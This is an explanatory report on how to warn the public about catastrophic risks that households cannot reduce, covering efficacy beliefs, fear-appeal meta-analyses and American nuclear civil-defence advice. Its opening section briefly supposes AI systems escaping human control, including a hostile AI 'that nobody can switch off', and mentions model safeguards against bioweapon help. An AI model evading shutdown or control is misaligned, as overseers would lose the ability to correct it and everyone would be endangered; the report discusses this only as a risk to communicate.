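# Public messages about catastrophic risks that individuals cannot reduce

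## What counts as a risk that individuals cannot reduce

Risk communication, the practice of telling people about dangers, usually includes instructions. A forecaster who warns of a hurricane also tells people when to leave, and a doctor who warns a patient about smoking offers help with stopping. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a nation or of humanity, up to extinction, and people can often do little to protect themselves from it. Personal protective action means anything people do to lower their own chance of harm, such as sheltering or storing food. Almost none of it would help a household in a full-scale nuclear war or the impact of an asteroid several kilometres wide. Officials and scientists who know of such a danger still have to decide whether to tell the public, and what to say.

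People who write public messages have had to decide before what to say about dangers that individuals cannot reduce, including nuclear attack, pandemics, climate change and incurable disease. The decision is pressing again because some of the people who build artificial intelligence now warn that it could kill everyone. Craig Oliver, a former communications director at Downing Street, gave a listener's response in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (2026): "What can we do? What can we say?" Oliver took the warnings seriously, but saw people in London reading their books as usual.

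An AI catastrophe could begin with a loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It could also come from large-scale misuse. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Experts disagree widely about loss of control, and some think extinction is implausible.

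Some of the people closest to AI have made private preparations for catastrophe. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) recounts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 about his store of guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and that Ilya Sutskever, once the company's chief scientist, reportedly told staff they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. But a bunker works against a danger that passes, such as fallout or a flood, after which people can still grow food. A hostile AI system that nobody can switch off would not pass, and stored food could at most help people survive a little longer. Stored food would be more useful against an engineered disease, since a few weeks' supply would let a family sit out the first wave, though not several years of waves.

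"AI risk" covers both dangers that a household can do something about and dangers that it can't. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, states that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That is true of extinction, but most of the harm AI can do falls well short of it, and ordinary precautions can reduce some of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes, among its goals for resilience, improving the public's ability to avoid AI scams, propaganda and fake content. A family that agrees on a password for emergency phone calls, for example, has real protection against a cloned voice. A message that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of danger will mislead people about one or the other.

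### Four beliefs about whether action works

People who hear a warning form a view of whether anything would help, and researchers break that view into several separate beliefs.

Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action, such as a tenant's confidence that he can screw a smoke alarm to the ceiling. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger, such as his expectation that the alarm would wake the family in time. People often have one belief without the other. A smoker may accept that quitting would save his lungs but doubt that he can do it. A nervous flyer knows she can cross her fingers but may not expect it to make the flight safer. According to *Visualizing the Invisible*, a study of messages about wildfire smoke, people need both beliefs before they will protect themselves. Telling people to store tinned food against extinction supplies only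 self-efficacy, because most of them can store the food but have no reason to expect it to protect them.

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger. Neighbours have it when they expect that clearing the street's drains together will keep water out of their houses, even if each knows that clearing one drain would make no difference. According to *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, people are more likely to join collective action the more they see themselves, their group and its actions as effective.

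Institutional efficacy is the belief that governments or other bodies are able and willing to reduce the danger. For example, people who drink tap water without worrying believe this of their water company. *Comparing coronavirus (COVID-19) and climate change perceptions* measured this belief by asking respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how far they trusted the UK government to take effective action on coronavirus and, separately, on climate change.

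Political scientists use a related idea, external efficacy, which is the belief that officials respond to what citizens ask of them. It differs from institutional efficacy, since someone can think a space agency is able to deflect an asteroid and also think that no letter of theirs would change its plans. To act on such a risk by writing to a legislator, a person needs to believe that they can write a sensible letter, that the legislator will take notice, and that the law they are asking for would work. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) measured these three kinds of belief in 1,426 Americans, most of whom had first read a short news story about climate change. Each belief was associated with a stronger intention to take political action, even after accounting for the other two. The study measured only intentions, and many people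 who intend to write to their senator never do.

### Fatalism, powerlessness and complacency

People may do nothing about a danger for several reasons that look the same from outside. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Powerlessness is the belief that one cannot change it oneself, though someone else might be able to. Complacency is the belief, without much reason, that others will handle it.

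Researchers have often blurred fatalism and helplessness. Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones (2014), in *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish*, started from 51 scales meant to measure fatalism. When Esparza pooled the questions from 29 of them, the answers fell into five clusters, with fatalism and helplessness in different ones. "I have learned that what is going to happen will happen" expresses fatalism, while "I feel that nothing I can do will change things" expresses helplessness. The two clusters had a correlation of 0.48, the highest of any pair, so people who hold one belief tend to hold the other, but many hold only one. The new scale is based on answers from 791 psychology students in El Paso about life in general, and people may sort their beliefs differently when the subject is nuclear war.

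A survey from the English city of Portsmouth, much of which lies on a tidal floodplain, gives a better idea of how common it might be to feel powerless without being fatalistic. Bunyan, Collins and Duffy (2016), in *Concern and Helplessness*, analysed interviews with 1,005 households from late 2007. Just over half the respondents (51.5%) thought they personally had little or no influence on tackling climate change in the city, but only 28.5% thought the same of the city council. About a quarter of all respondents felt helpless themselves but thought the council had some influence. "Tackling" is ambiguous here, since some respondents may have been thinking of sea walls and others of carbon emissions, and a council can do much more about sea walls. The odds of being concerned about climate change were only about a quarter as high among respondents who felt helpless as among the others. Because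 people were interviewed only once, the survey can't show whether the helplessness came first or whether people who weren't worried had never looked for anything to do.

The data show less complacency than one might expect. In *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions*, the most common reason young people in Britain gave for not acting on climate change was that the job belonged to someone else, such as corporations. The next was that individual action was pointless. But a person can believe that corporations should fix the problem while expecting them to do nothing. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* found something closer to that outlook among young people outside activism. Many felt they had no power beside governments and companies, and this feeling went along with hopelessness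 and disengagement. Activists and volunteers in the same study described much of the same fear and anger, but for them these feelings could also be a spur to act.

The difference between feeling powerless and being complacent matters to anyone drafting a warning. News that ten thousand letters once changed a law is useful to someone who feels powerless. It may do nothing for complacent people, who already assume that others are writing the letters, and a line such as "experts are working on it" could make them more complacent. These beliefs are not always mistaken. A passenger is sensible to leave air traffic control to the controllers, and a person who thinks they cannot personally stop a nuclear war is right. Even fatalism would be accurate about a nearby exploding star, but it is much harder to defend about a danger that people are creating themselves.

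### How much personal action helps

One way to grade dangers is by the share of their own risk that a person could remove by acting alone. A seat belt removes a large share of the risk of dying in a crash, but nothing sold in a hardware shop removes any lasting share of the risk of extinction. The order in the table is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Danger | What a household can do for itself | What remains |
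|---|---|---|
| Car crash | Wear seat belts, drive sober | Other drivers, bad roads |
| Severe storm | Leave early, store water | Mostly damage to property, for those able to leave |
| Pandemic | Keep its distance, wear masks, accept a vaccine once one exists | A good deal, which depends on the neighbours and on the vaccine makers |
| Large nuclear war | Shelter from fallout, if it lives outside the blast zones | Collapse of food supply, power and medicine |
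| Extinction | Nothing that lasts | All of it |

Averages don't show how much people's ability to protect themselves varies. A storm that is a nuisance to a family with a car can kill a family without one, and sheltering from fallout may save people in a distant village but do nothing for those near the explosion.

The table also leaves out what people can do together, which doesn't follow the same order. Bunyan and colleagues treat flood defence and slowing climate change as public goods, meaning benefits that nobody can be shut out of once they exist. A city or national government can build a sea wall that protects everyone behind it, but cutting emissions enough to protect everyone on Earth takes agreement between countries. A household can do very little alone about either problem, but it has far better reason to expect results from its council on flooding. A "risk that individuals cannot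 reduce" therefore means one against which personal protective action does next to nothing, though it may still be worth joining an effort to reduce it for everybody.

### What one person's share of a common effort is worth

Suppose ten million people campaign for a treaty and together cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%. On average, each campaigner has lowered the risk by one in a billion.

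One campaigner's effort lowers their own risk of death by about one in a billion, which is worth almost nothing to them. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death should, at the same rate, pay one cent for that reduction. The 7.99 billion people who did not campaign also get the same protection as the ten million who did, so anyone thinking only of themselves would leave the campaigning to others.

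Human extinction would kill all eight billion people alive. If ten million campaigners together lowered its probability by one percentage point, they would save 80 million expected lives (the number of deaths multiplied by the change in their probability), or eight lives each. Each campaigner's small effort therefore does little for their own safety but a great deal, in expectation, to protect other people.

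The estimate of eight lives per campaigner assumes that the campaigners' contributions are equal on average. If the campaign achieves a hundredth as much, each campaigner's share is 0.08 of a life, and if the treaty makes matters worse, the share is negative. In any real case, the main difficulty is knowing whether the assumed effect of one percentage point is roughly right.

The calculation also changes if the effort works only above a threshold. Suppose the treaty passes if at least ten million people press for it, and any smaller number achieves nothing. If nine million or twelve million others join, one more person makes no difference. One person's decision matters only when exactly 9,999,999 others join, and then it saves all 80 million lives. The expected number of lives saved by joining is therefore 80 million multiplied by the chance that exactly 9,999,999 others join.

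For someone who thinks every turnout from five to fifteen million is about equally likely, that chance is roughly one in ten million and the answer is again eight lives. If the likely turnouts span only 100,000 and the threshold falls among them, the answer is 800. If everyone can see that the campaign will fall millions short, it is practically zero. So with a threshold, the value of joining depends partly on how many others people believe will join, and a warning that changes those beliefs also changes that value.

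### Five things an authority can do

A government, a scientific body or anyone else with knowledge of such a danger has roughly five choices.

1. Stay silent. This spares people distress they can't use, and it leaves them out of any decision about the danger.
2. Reassure. That is honest when the risk really is small or in capable hands. Otherwise it is false reassurance, a message that makes people feel safer than the facts justify.
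3. Give survival advice. It suits the upper rows of the table. Near the bottom, it can become false reassurance too, because people reasonably assume that officials would not recommend something useless.
4. Warn plainly: say what the danger is, how likely it seems and how little a household can do, and ask for nothing.
5. Warn and ask for collective action, such as votes, letters or support for a treaty.

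Campaign groups already ask the public to press lawmakers to act on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, argues in *Take Action* that policymakers will pay attention to the problem if enough constituents demand it. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* calls for a ban on superintelligence and offers online tools for contacting lawmakers that take one to three minutes to use.

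A government is in an odder position, because it can hardly tell citizens to write to the government. It would more naturally describe what it plans to do and ask for their support. Either request puts the speaker's credibility at risk. If the lawmakers won't listen, or the ban wouldn't work, then writing a letter is like stocking a cupboard with tinned food, which is easy to do but gives no protection.

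## What experiments on frightening messages have found

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how fear affects behavior by testing fear appeals. These are messages, such as a leaflet that shows a diseased lung and urges smokers to quit, that describe a threat to persuade people to take a recommended action. Some early researchers thought moderate fear worked best because too much would lead to defensive avoidance, in which people manage their fear by denying, dismissing or not thinking about the threat instead of acting on it. Later theories gave less weight to the amount of fear and more to whether people believe they can do something about the threat.

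### Two theories of how people react to a threat

The psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975. According to *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, he proposed that people make two appraisals. Suppose a homeowner reads that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, may be collecting in her cellar. Her threat appraisal covers how bad lung cancer would be (severity) and how likely her house is to have the gas (susceptibility). Her coping appraisal covers whether a ventilation fan would clear the gas (response efficacy) and whether she could get and install one (self-efficacy). If both appraisals are high, she is motivated to protect herself.

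How the two appraisals combine matters a great deal for dangers that individuals cannot reduce. A bad enough threat can still motivate someone who has no faith in the remedy if the appraisals add up, but not if they multiply. A person who rates the threat at 9 out of 10 and the remedy at 0 has a sum of 9 but a product of 0. Researchers were still working on this half a century after Rogers, and it was one of the questions behind the seven American studies of climate messages in *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (2024).

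Kim Witte, a communication researcher, put the appraisals in order in her 1992 extended parallel process model. According to *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, the model starts with the threat. If the homeowner thinks radon is a minor problem, or a problem only for other people's houses, she ignores the leaflet. If she thinks it is a serious threat to her own house, she feels afraid and considers whether the fan would work and whether she could manage it. If she thinks so, she controls the danger by ordering the fan, and otherwise she tries to control her fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing it down and rejecting the message among the ways people control fear. The homeowner might throw the leaflet away, for example, or decide that the radon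 company wrote it to sell fans.

In Witte's model, people react only if they think the threat is serious, and how they react depends on their belief in the remedy. Someone who takes human extinction seriously will find no household remedy for it, so the model predicts that she will control her fear rather than the danger. The people Craig Oliver saw reading their books in London may have been doing this, or they may never have taken the threat seriously.

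### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses have statistically combined the results of hundreds of experiments on fear appeals. Most report an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *d* of 0.29 means that about 61% of the people who saw the message scored above the average of those who didn't. If the message made no difference, *d* would be zero and the share would be 50%.

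*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in total and found an average effect of 0.29. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The outcome combined whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each experiment had measured. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) found an average effect of 0.52 across 65 studies with about 30,000 people in total. It covered more than twenty health issues, and stronger beliefs about both the threat and the remedy generally went with more protective intentions and behaviour.

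Beyond a certain point, more fear doesn't seem to help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). This is poor support for the early idea that too much fear puts people off, but it also gives campaigners little reason to make a warning more gruesome.

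Information about the remedy makes a clearer difference. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear produced the most behaviour change when combined with high efficacy, and the most defensive responses when combined with low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages did not.

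Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested which kind of efficacy statement makes frightening messages more effective. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour. The overall effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message stated that the recommended action works, as in "a condom prevents infection", and 0.18 when the message gave no such information. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without).

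A further analysis covered only experiments that varied fear and efficacy within the same study, which left 19 comparisons and 2,166 people. Frightening messages with encouraging efficacy information were more effective than equally frightening ones that left it out or cast doubt on the action. The effect size was 0.79, more than twice that of the fear appeals themselves. Messages that covered only response efficacy (whether the action works) did about as well, at 0.73, as those that also covered self-efficacy (whether people can take the action), at 0.81.

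Confidence in one's own abilities, or self-efficacy, may still matter. Only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied it separately from response efficacy, and *Meta-analysis on application of Protection Motivation Theory in preventive behaviors against COVID-19* found it to be the most important of Rogers's beliefs for explaining who took precautions. The two results can both be right, because people who already feel able to take a precaution are more likely to take it, but a leaflet that says it's easy may not make people feel more able.

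| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | What counted as an outcome | Main result (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen, 2000 | 8 to 24 comparisons for each efficacy result | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour, defensive responses | 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour for statements that the action works |
| Peters and colleagues, 2013 | 6 studies | Behaviour only | 0.31 for threat, but only with high efficacy |
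| Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015 | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022 | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 with a statement that the action works, 0.18 without |

The figures for Witte and Allen are conversions by Bigsby and Albarracín from the original correlations.

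### Why reviewers disagree about backfiring

Critics of fear appeals rely most on the smallest review in the table, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013). It accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71).

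In the six studies that Peters and colleagues analyzed, people who got both threat and efficacy did better than those who got only efficacy by 0.31, and better than those who got only threat by 0.71. People who got only threat therefore did about 0.4 worse than those who got only efficacy. If efficacy alone had no effect, then frightening people without offering a remedy left them about 0.4 worse off than no intervention. Six studies are too few to establish that, and Peters and colleagues didn't report it as a reliable effect, but it helps explain why they advised using threatening messages only after pilot studies had shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

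Kok, Peters and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances" and that people with low efficacy react defensively. Tannenbaum and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite conclusion from far more data. They found very few circumstances in which fear appeals did not work and none in which they backfired. They concluded that the evidence supported the weak hypothesis, that fear appeals do less good without efficacy statements, and refuted the strong one, that fear appeals do harm without them.

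Much of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers chose to count. Peters and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of fear. In a 2016 post on Sciencer, a site for people who design behaviour-change campaigns, one of the three blamed the earlier confusion on reviewers who hadn't been strict enough in choosing studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues wanted to know whether frightening messages work, and preferred to compare them with no message when an experiment allowed it. But a message about tetanus tells people that a vaccine exists as well as frightening them, so if they get vaccinated, fear may be only part of the reason.

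People may also believe that they can protect themselves even when a message doesn't say so. Almost everyone already knows that seat belts work, so a frightening film about car crashes doesn't have to mention it. Witte and Allen noted that people rely on past experience and prior beliefs when a message leaves efficacy out. The average effect of 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements therefore includes many people who could easily think of something useful to do, and we can learn little from it about people who think that nothing would help.

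Results also depend on the outcome measured, because stated intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, 42 of them published from 2020 to 2024, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, an experiment on tetanus, measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal did no better than one without. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that road-safety messages made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64). But Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 27 driving samples and found an average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour of only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

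The two reviews also define "backfire" differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues used it to mean that people moved away from the recommendation, for example by smoking more. Witte and Allen also counted defensive responses, such as refusing to think about the subject or resenting the message. A smoker might book a clinic appointment but turn over the cigarette packet to avoid seeing the picture. That would count as a success in the first review and as a success with some defensive avoidance in the second, so the findings can differ without contradicting each other.

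Frightening messages can also backfire in individual experiments even when they do not on average. In one experiment in the Tannenbaum data, Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The effect was 1.40 when the message told them that this would be easy and −0.60 when it left efficacy low. Each comparison included 22 people, so neither figure is precise.

Taken together, the evidence strongly supports the weak hypothesis, that frightening messages do more when people have a remedy they believe in. The evidence that such messages make behaviour worse is thin, and researchers on both sides accept that fear does little for people who doubt that they can act. The remaining dispute for someone writing a warning is whether fear without a remedy helps a little, has no effect or does slight harm.

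### Messages that mention death

A warning about extinction is also a reminder of death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves against the thought, at first by pushing it away or arguing with it. Later they look for reassurance in things that make them feel valuable, such as their looks, their achievements or the values of their culture.

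If the theory is right, a message that mentions death could encourage the behavior it warns against. A young man told that sunbathing may kill him might sunbathe more, because a tan makes him feel attractive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with the 89 samples whose messages used the word "death". When the message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. The difference was in the direction the theory predicts, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the data did not support the prediction.

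Two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little. The difference calculated from the published intervals is 0.59, give or take about 0.56, which only just excludes zero. However, one of the averages comes from only six samples, the comparison was one of several, and a separate regression by Tannenbaum and colleagues supported their conclusion. They also coded messages crudely, counting a smoking message that never used the word "death" as not mentioning death, though most readers would have thought of it anyway.

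*Fear and Death* (2013), a conference paper that pooled 80 studies, found more support for the theory. When the threat of death was explicit and efficacy was high, frightening messages persuaded more than when the threat was only implied. Implied threats with low efficacy backfired. On this evidence, a message that hints at death and offers no remedy may be worse than one that states the threat openly and gives people something to do. The paper provided less evidence on the case most relevant to this report, a message that states the threat openly but offers no remedy.

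Terror management theory is now in some doubt. Because journals tend to publish positive results and leave out failures, Chen and colleagues assessed between 643 and 825 studies of reminders of death in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025). Replication Index's commentary on their work, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggested that it may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) also described considerable uncertainty about the size of the theory's effects. So the prediction that people will recoil from any message that mentions death is a weak reason for leaving death out of a warning.

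### Warnings with no remedy to offer

The experiments have a serious limitation when applied to catastrophic risk, because nearly all of them recommend a personal action that works. Their messages ask people to use condoms, get a tetanus jab, check for lumps or stop smoking, and the researchers then measure whether people do it or intend to. A warning that asks for nothing isn't a fear appeal by the usual definition, and its effect can't be measured this way because it makes no recommendation for people to follow.

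The closest evidence in the data on risks that individuals cannot reduce comes from messages that said or implied that the recommended action might not work. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons of this kind, with 1,311 people. One message told readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. The average effect of these messages was 0.23, although theory predicts that they should fail or do harm. Messages without any information on whether the action worked did about as well. Bigsby and Albarracín warned against drawing conclusions from so few comparisons. The condom example also differs from a risk that individuals cannot reduce, because a condom that sometimes fails is still well worth using, while tinned food gives no protection against extinction.

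There are few such studies, partly because researchers consider it unethical to persuade people that protection doesn't work when it does. That objection doesn't apply where protection is ineffective, because the experimenter would be telling the truth, though it would still frighten people.

Another difficulty is that about 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, where the person who acts is usually the one who benefits. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment, where most of the benefit of any one person's effort goes to others. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a broader group of messages about the environment and society. The figures of 0.06 and 0.24 each come from 13 samples or fewer, and the topics differ in other ways too, so these results are only a hint that fear appeals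 work less well when the danger is shared.

*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compared 80 sets of results from experimental messages with 19 from events such as wars and hurricanes, and found about the same level of fear in both. This weakens critics' long-held suspicion that experiments can't frighten people as much as real events do. However, the experimental messages were about dangers people can escape.

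Defensive avoidance also has different effects when people cannot escape the danger. A smoker who refuses to think about lung cancer may die of it, but a person who refuses to think about a large asteroid is as safe as a neighbour who worries about it, and she sleeps better. She may, however, lose the chance to prepare herself or to support a public effort to deal with the danger. Experiments that measure only whether people follow advice would miss both of these effects.

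Asking for collective action gives people a remedy, but unlike quitting smoking, this remedy depends on what other people do. Researchers have begun to extend the theories to collective risks. The seven climate studies mentioned above added measures of collective threat, psychologists in the 1980s applied protection motivation theory to preventing nuclear war, and more recent experiments have tested messages about AI catastrophe. A direct test of a plain warning would need to compare people who hear only about the danger with people who also hear about a collective remedy, and measure weeks later what each group believes, whether they have avoided the subject and whether they have acted.

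## American civil defence advice, from Duck and Cover to the Hawaii alert

The United States government came close to running an experiment that no researcher could, keeping people in fear of a nuclear attack for years to see what they would do. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In December 1950 President Harry Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) to plan for an attack and teach the public how to survive one. Officials gave survival advice, some of it good, rather than keeping quiet or giving a warning alone.

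### What officials told people in the early 1950s

The National Security Resources Board's *Survival Under Atomic Attack* (1951), which the city of Boston reprinted for its residents, told readers that they could "live through an atom bomb raid" without a Geiger counter or special training. They should get into a basement, or else lie beside a solid building or in a ditch. Its advice to anyone with only a second's warning was "Fall flat on your face", because more than half of all wounds came from the blast throwing people about or hitting them with debris. Afterwards, people should wait a few minutes before going outside, stick to canned and bottled food, and start no rumours.

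The booklet also contained the odds of dying, for a bomb of roughly the Hiroshima size that went off in the air without warning.

| Distance from the explosion | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| Under half a mile | About 9 in 10 |
| Half a mile to 1 mile | 5 in 10 |
| 1 to 1½ miles | 15 in 100 |
| 1½ to 2 miles | 2 or 3 in 100 |
| Over 2 miles | Practically none |

If people were spread evenly within two miles of the explosion, these odds would mean about one death in five. So the Board had some reason to promise careful readers "far better than an even chance" of survival. But the odds were for one bomb of one size, and the Board dismissed the idea of much bigger bombs as "loose talk of imaginary weapons".

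In 1951 the FCDA made *Duck and Cover*, a film for schoolchildren featuring a cartoon turtle named Bert, with the National Education Association. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) quotes its lesson: "Bert ducks and covers, but he has his shelter on his back." Children were to get under a desk, against a wall or into a ditch when they saw the flash. This advice was more sensible than it sounds, because the blast wave travels much more slowly than the flash. A child ten miles from a very large bomb would have perhaps half a minute to get away from the window before it broke. But the lessons with Bert never mentioned radiation, according to Origins, a history site at Ohio State University.

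The FCDA advertised all this heavily. In a 1953 radio spot, reproduced in Columbia University's *Civil Defense Literature*, a mother and son check off powdered milk and canned meat for the shelter. In 1952 the agency's Alert America convoys, lorries full of models and films of atomic attack, toured some seventy cities over nine months and drew 1.1 million visitors.

### Why the government wanted people to feel they could survive

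The sociologist Guy Oakes thinks the advice had a purpose beyond saving lives. American policy was to deter a Soviet attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. According to Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, this required the American public to support the threat as well as Soviet leaders to believe it. Americans had to accept the risk that deterrence would fail, and they would do so only if they thought the resulting war would be tolerable. Civil defence was supposed to persuade them that it would be. Oakes had developed the argument with Andrew Grossman in an article whose title begins "Managing Nuclear Terror". The FCDA had to frighten people enough to make them volunteer, but not so much that they stopped supporting deterrence.

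Oakes's best evidence is the gap between what officials told the public and what they told each other. From 1954 the government rehearsed for a nuclear attack every year in an exercise called Operation Alert. For the June 1955 exercise, planners estimated that 8.2 million people would die and 24 million would lose their homes. The White House gave reporters the news from a single press centre in Richmond, Virginia, and the coverage was meant to convince the public that the country could cope. But President Dwight Eisenhower told his Cabinet that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" in such conditions.

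The following January, Eisenhower wrote in his diary about a secret study of a Soviet attack, in which about 65% of the population would need medical care and most of them would not get it. The size of the Soviet stockpile would limit the damage much more than any American preparation would, and a month's warning would make little difference. The FCDA kept telling families they could survive by keeping calm and following a few rules.

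Some of this has a less sinister explanation. An official history by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (1981) blames the weakness of civil defence on neglect by presidents and Congresses. Between 1951 and 1953 Congress provided only about a tenth of the money Truman asked for, which would be odd if the government thought its whole strategy depended on the programme. Oakes can answer that the strategy needed only the publicity, which was the cheap part. I think mixed motives are more likely. A leaflet writer in 1951 could want both to save lives and to keep the public firm, and Oakes himself dates the loss of confidence among senior officials to 1955. The early advice was optimistic, but the people giving it seem to have believed it. After 1955 it is harder to avoid calling the advice false reassurance.

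### How hydrogen bombs changed what the advice was worth

The United States set off its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. In March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, it exploded a hydrogen bomb with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. That is 750 times the 20,000 tons of the bomb in the 1951 booklet, so the "imaginary" weapon existed about three years after the booklet.

According to a rule in the booklet, a bomb eight times as powerful causes blast damage twice as far away. In general, the distance grows with the cube root of the power, so a bomb 750 times as powerful causes the same damage about nine times as far away. The radius within which nine people in ten would die therefore grows from half a mile to about four and a half miles, and heavy damage to houses reaches about 18 miles instead of two. Falling flat would still help, but mainly people in the outer suburbs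 and beyond.

Fallout did even more to make the old advice obsolete. When a bomb explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks up earth, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb and falls back as particles about the size of table salt. Castle Bravo's fallout covered 7,000 square miles of ocean and poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The 1951 booklet covered bursts near the ground, but it advised people to stay indoors for at least an hour, or perhaps three or four, and described a car with the windows rolled up as adequate cover. By the government's later figures, fallout might take four to six hours to reach a town a hundred miles away. Someone there who followed the old advice, and heard nothing further, could have gone outside just before the fallout landed.

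In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that fallout from a hydrogen bomb could kill people as far as 140 miles away. Val Peterson, head of the FCDA, told city dwellers that they could "Stay and die, or move out and survive." But the roads could not carry everyone, and people stuck on them would have had no protection from fallout. Peterson suggested digging ditches beside the highways. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite on a missile that could reach America in about half an hour, which left no time to evacuate a city. By 1958 official policy favoured home shelters, so within seven years Washington had gone from advising people to take cover to advising them to leave, and back again.

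### The case for a fallout shelter

In a televised speech in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy urged families to prepare. That December, the Department of Defense published *Fallout Protection* (1961), which was much franker than the booklet of ten years before. It warned that a major attack would kill millions and that no practical programme could prevent this, but said that shelters could save millions of others who would otherwise die.

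The calculations behind this advice were reasonable. A family could build a basement shelter with about $150 of materials, and it would cut the danger from fallout at least a hundredfold. A dose of 1,000 roentgens (a unit of radiation) over a few days is certain to kill, but a hundredth of that, 10 roentgens, is about what the department estimated a person receives from natural sources in a lifetime. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1959 that an attack would kill 50 million Americans, but that civil defence could cut radiation casualties from 25% to 3%.

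These figures apply only to people who escape the blast and fire, and only to the first danger they would face. A family that came out after two weeks might find no electricity, no medicine and no food in the shops. Oakes illustrates this with the hot shower that the 1951 booklet prescribed for washing off radioactive dust. The shower works only if the water plant is standing and its staff have come to work. Oakes argues that civil defence can't work unless society is in good enough shape to supply the shower, in which case people don't need civil defence.

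This argument goes too far. A cellar wall stops radiation even if nobody goes to work, and one region can lose its water supply while another keeps it. In an attack with one bomb or a few, shelter could save many lives. The argument gets stronger as the number of bombs rises, because fewer undamaged areas remain to send help.

### Who built one

Kenneth Rose's *One Nation Underground* records that by 1960 most Americans had not made any preparations for nuclear war or thought about making any, partly because they saw this as the government's job. Kennedy's speech prompted heavy promotion of shelters. Forty manufacturers offered them, some for more than $4,000, and *Life* put the subject on its cover. But by one estimate the country had only about 200,000 shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households.

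The true number may be higher, since many owners hid their shelters from the neighbours. Heibel (2023) considers the exact number impossible to know in *Unintended Protection Factor*, a master's thesis on the shelter programme. But even if owners had hidden four out of every five shelters, fewer than one household in fifty would have had a shelter.

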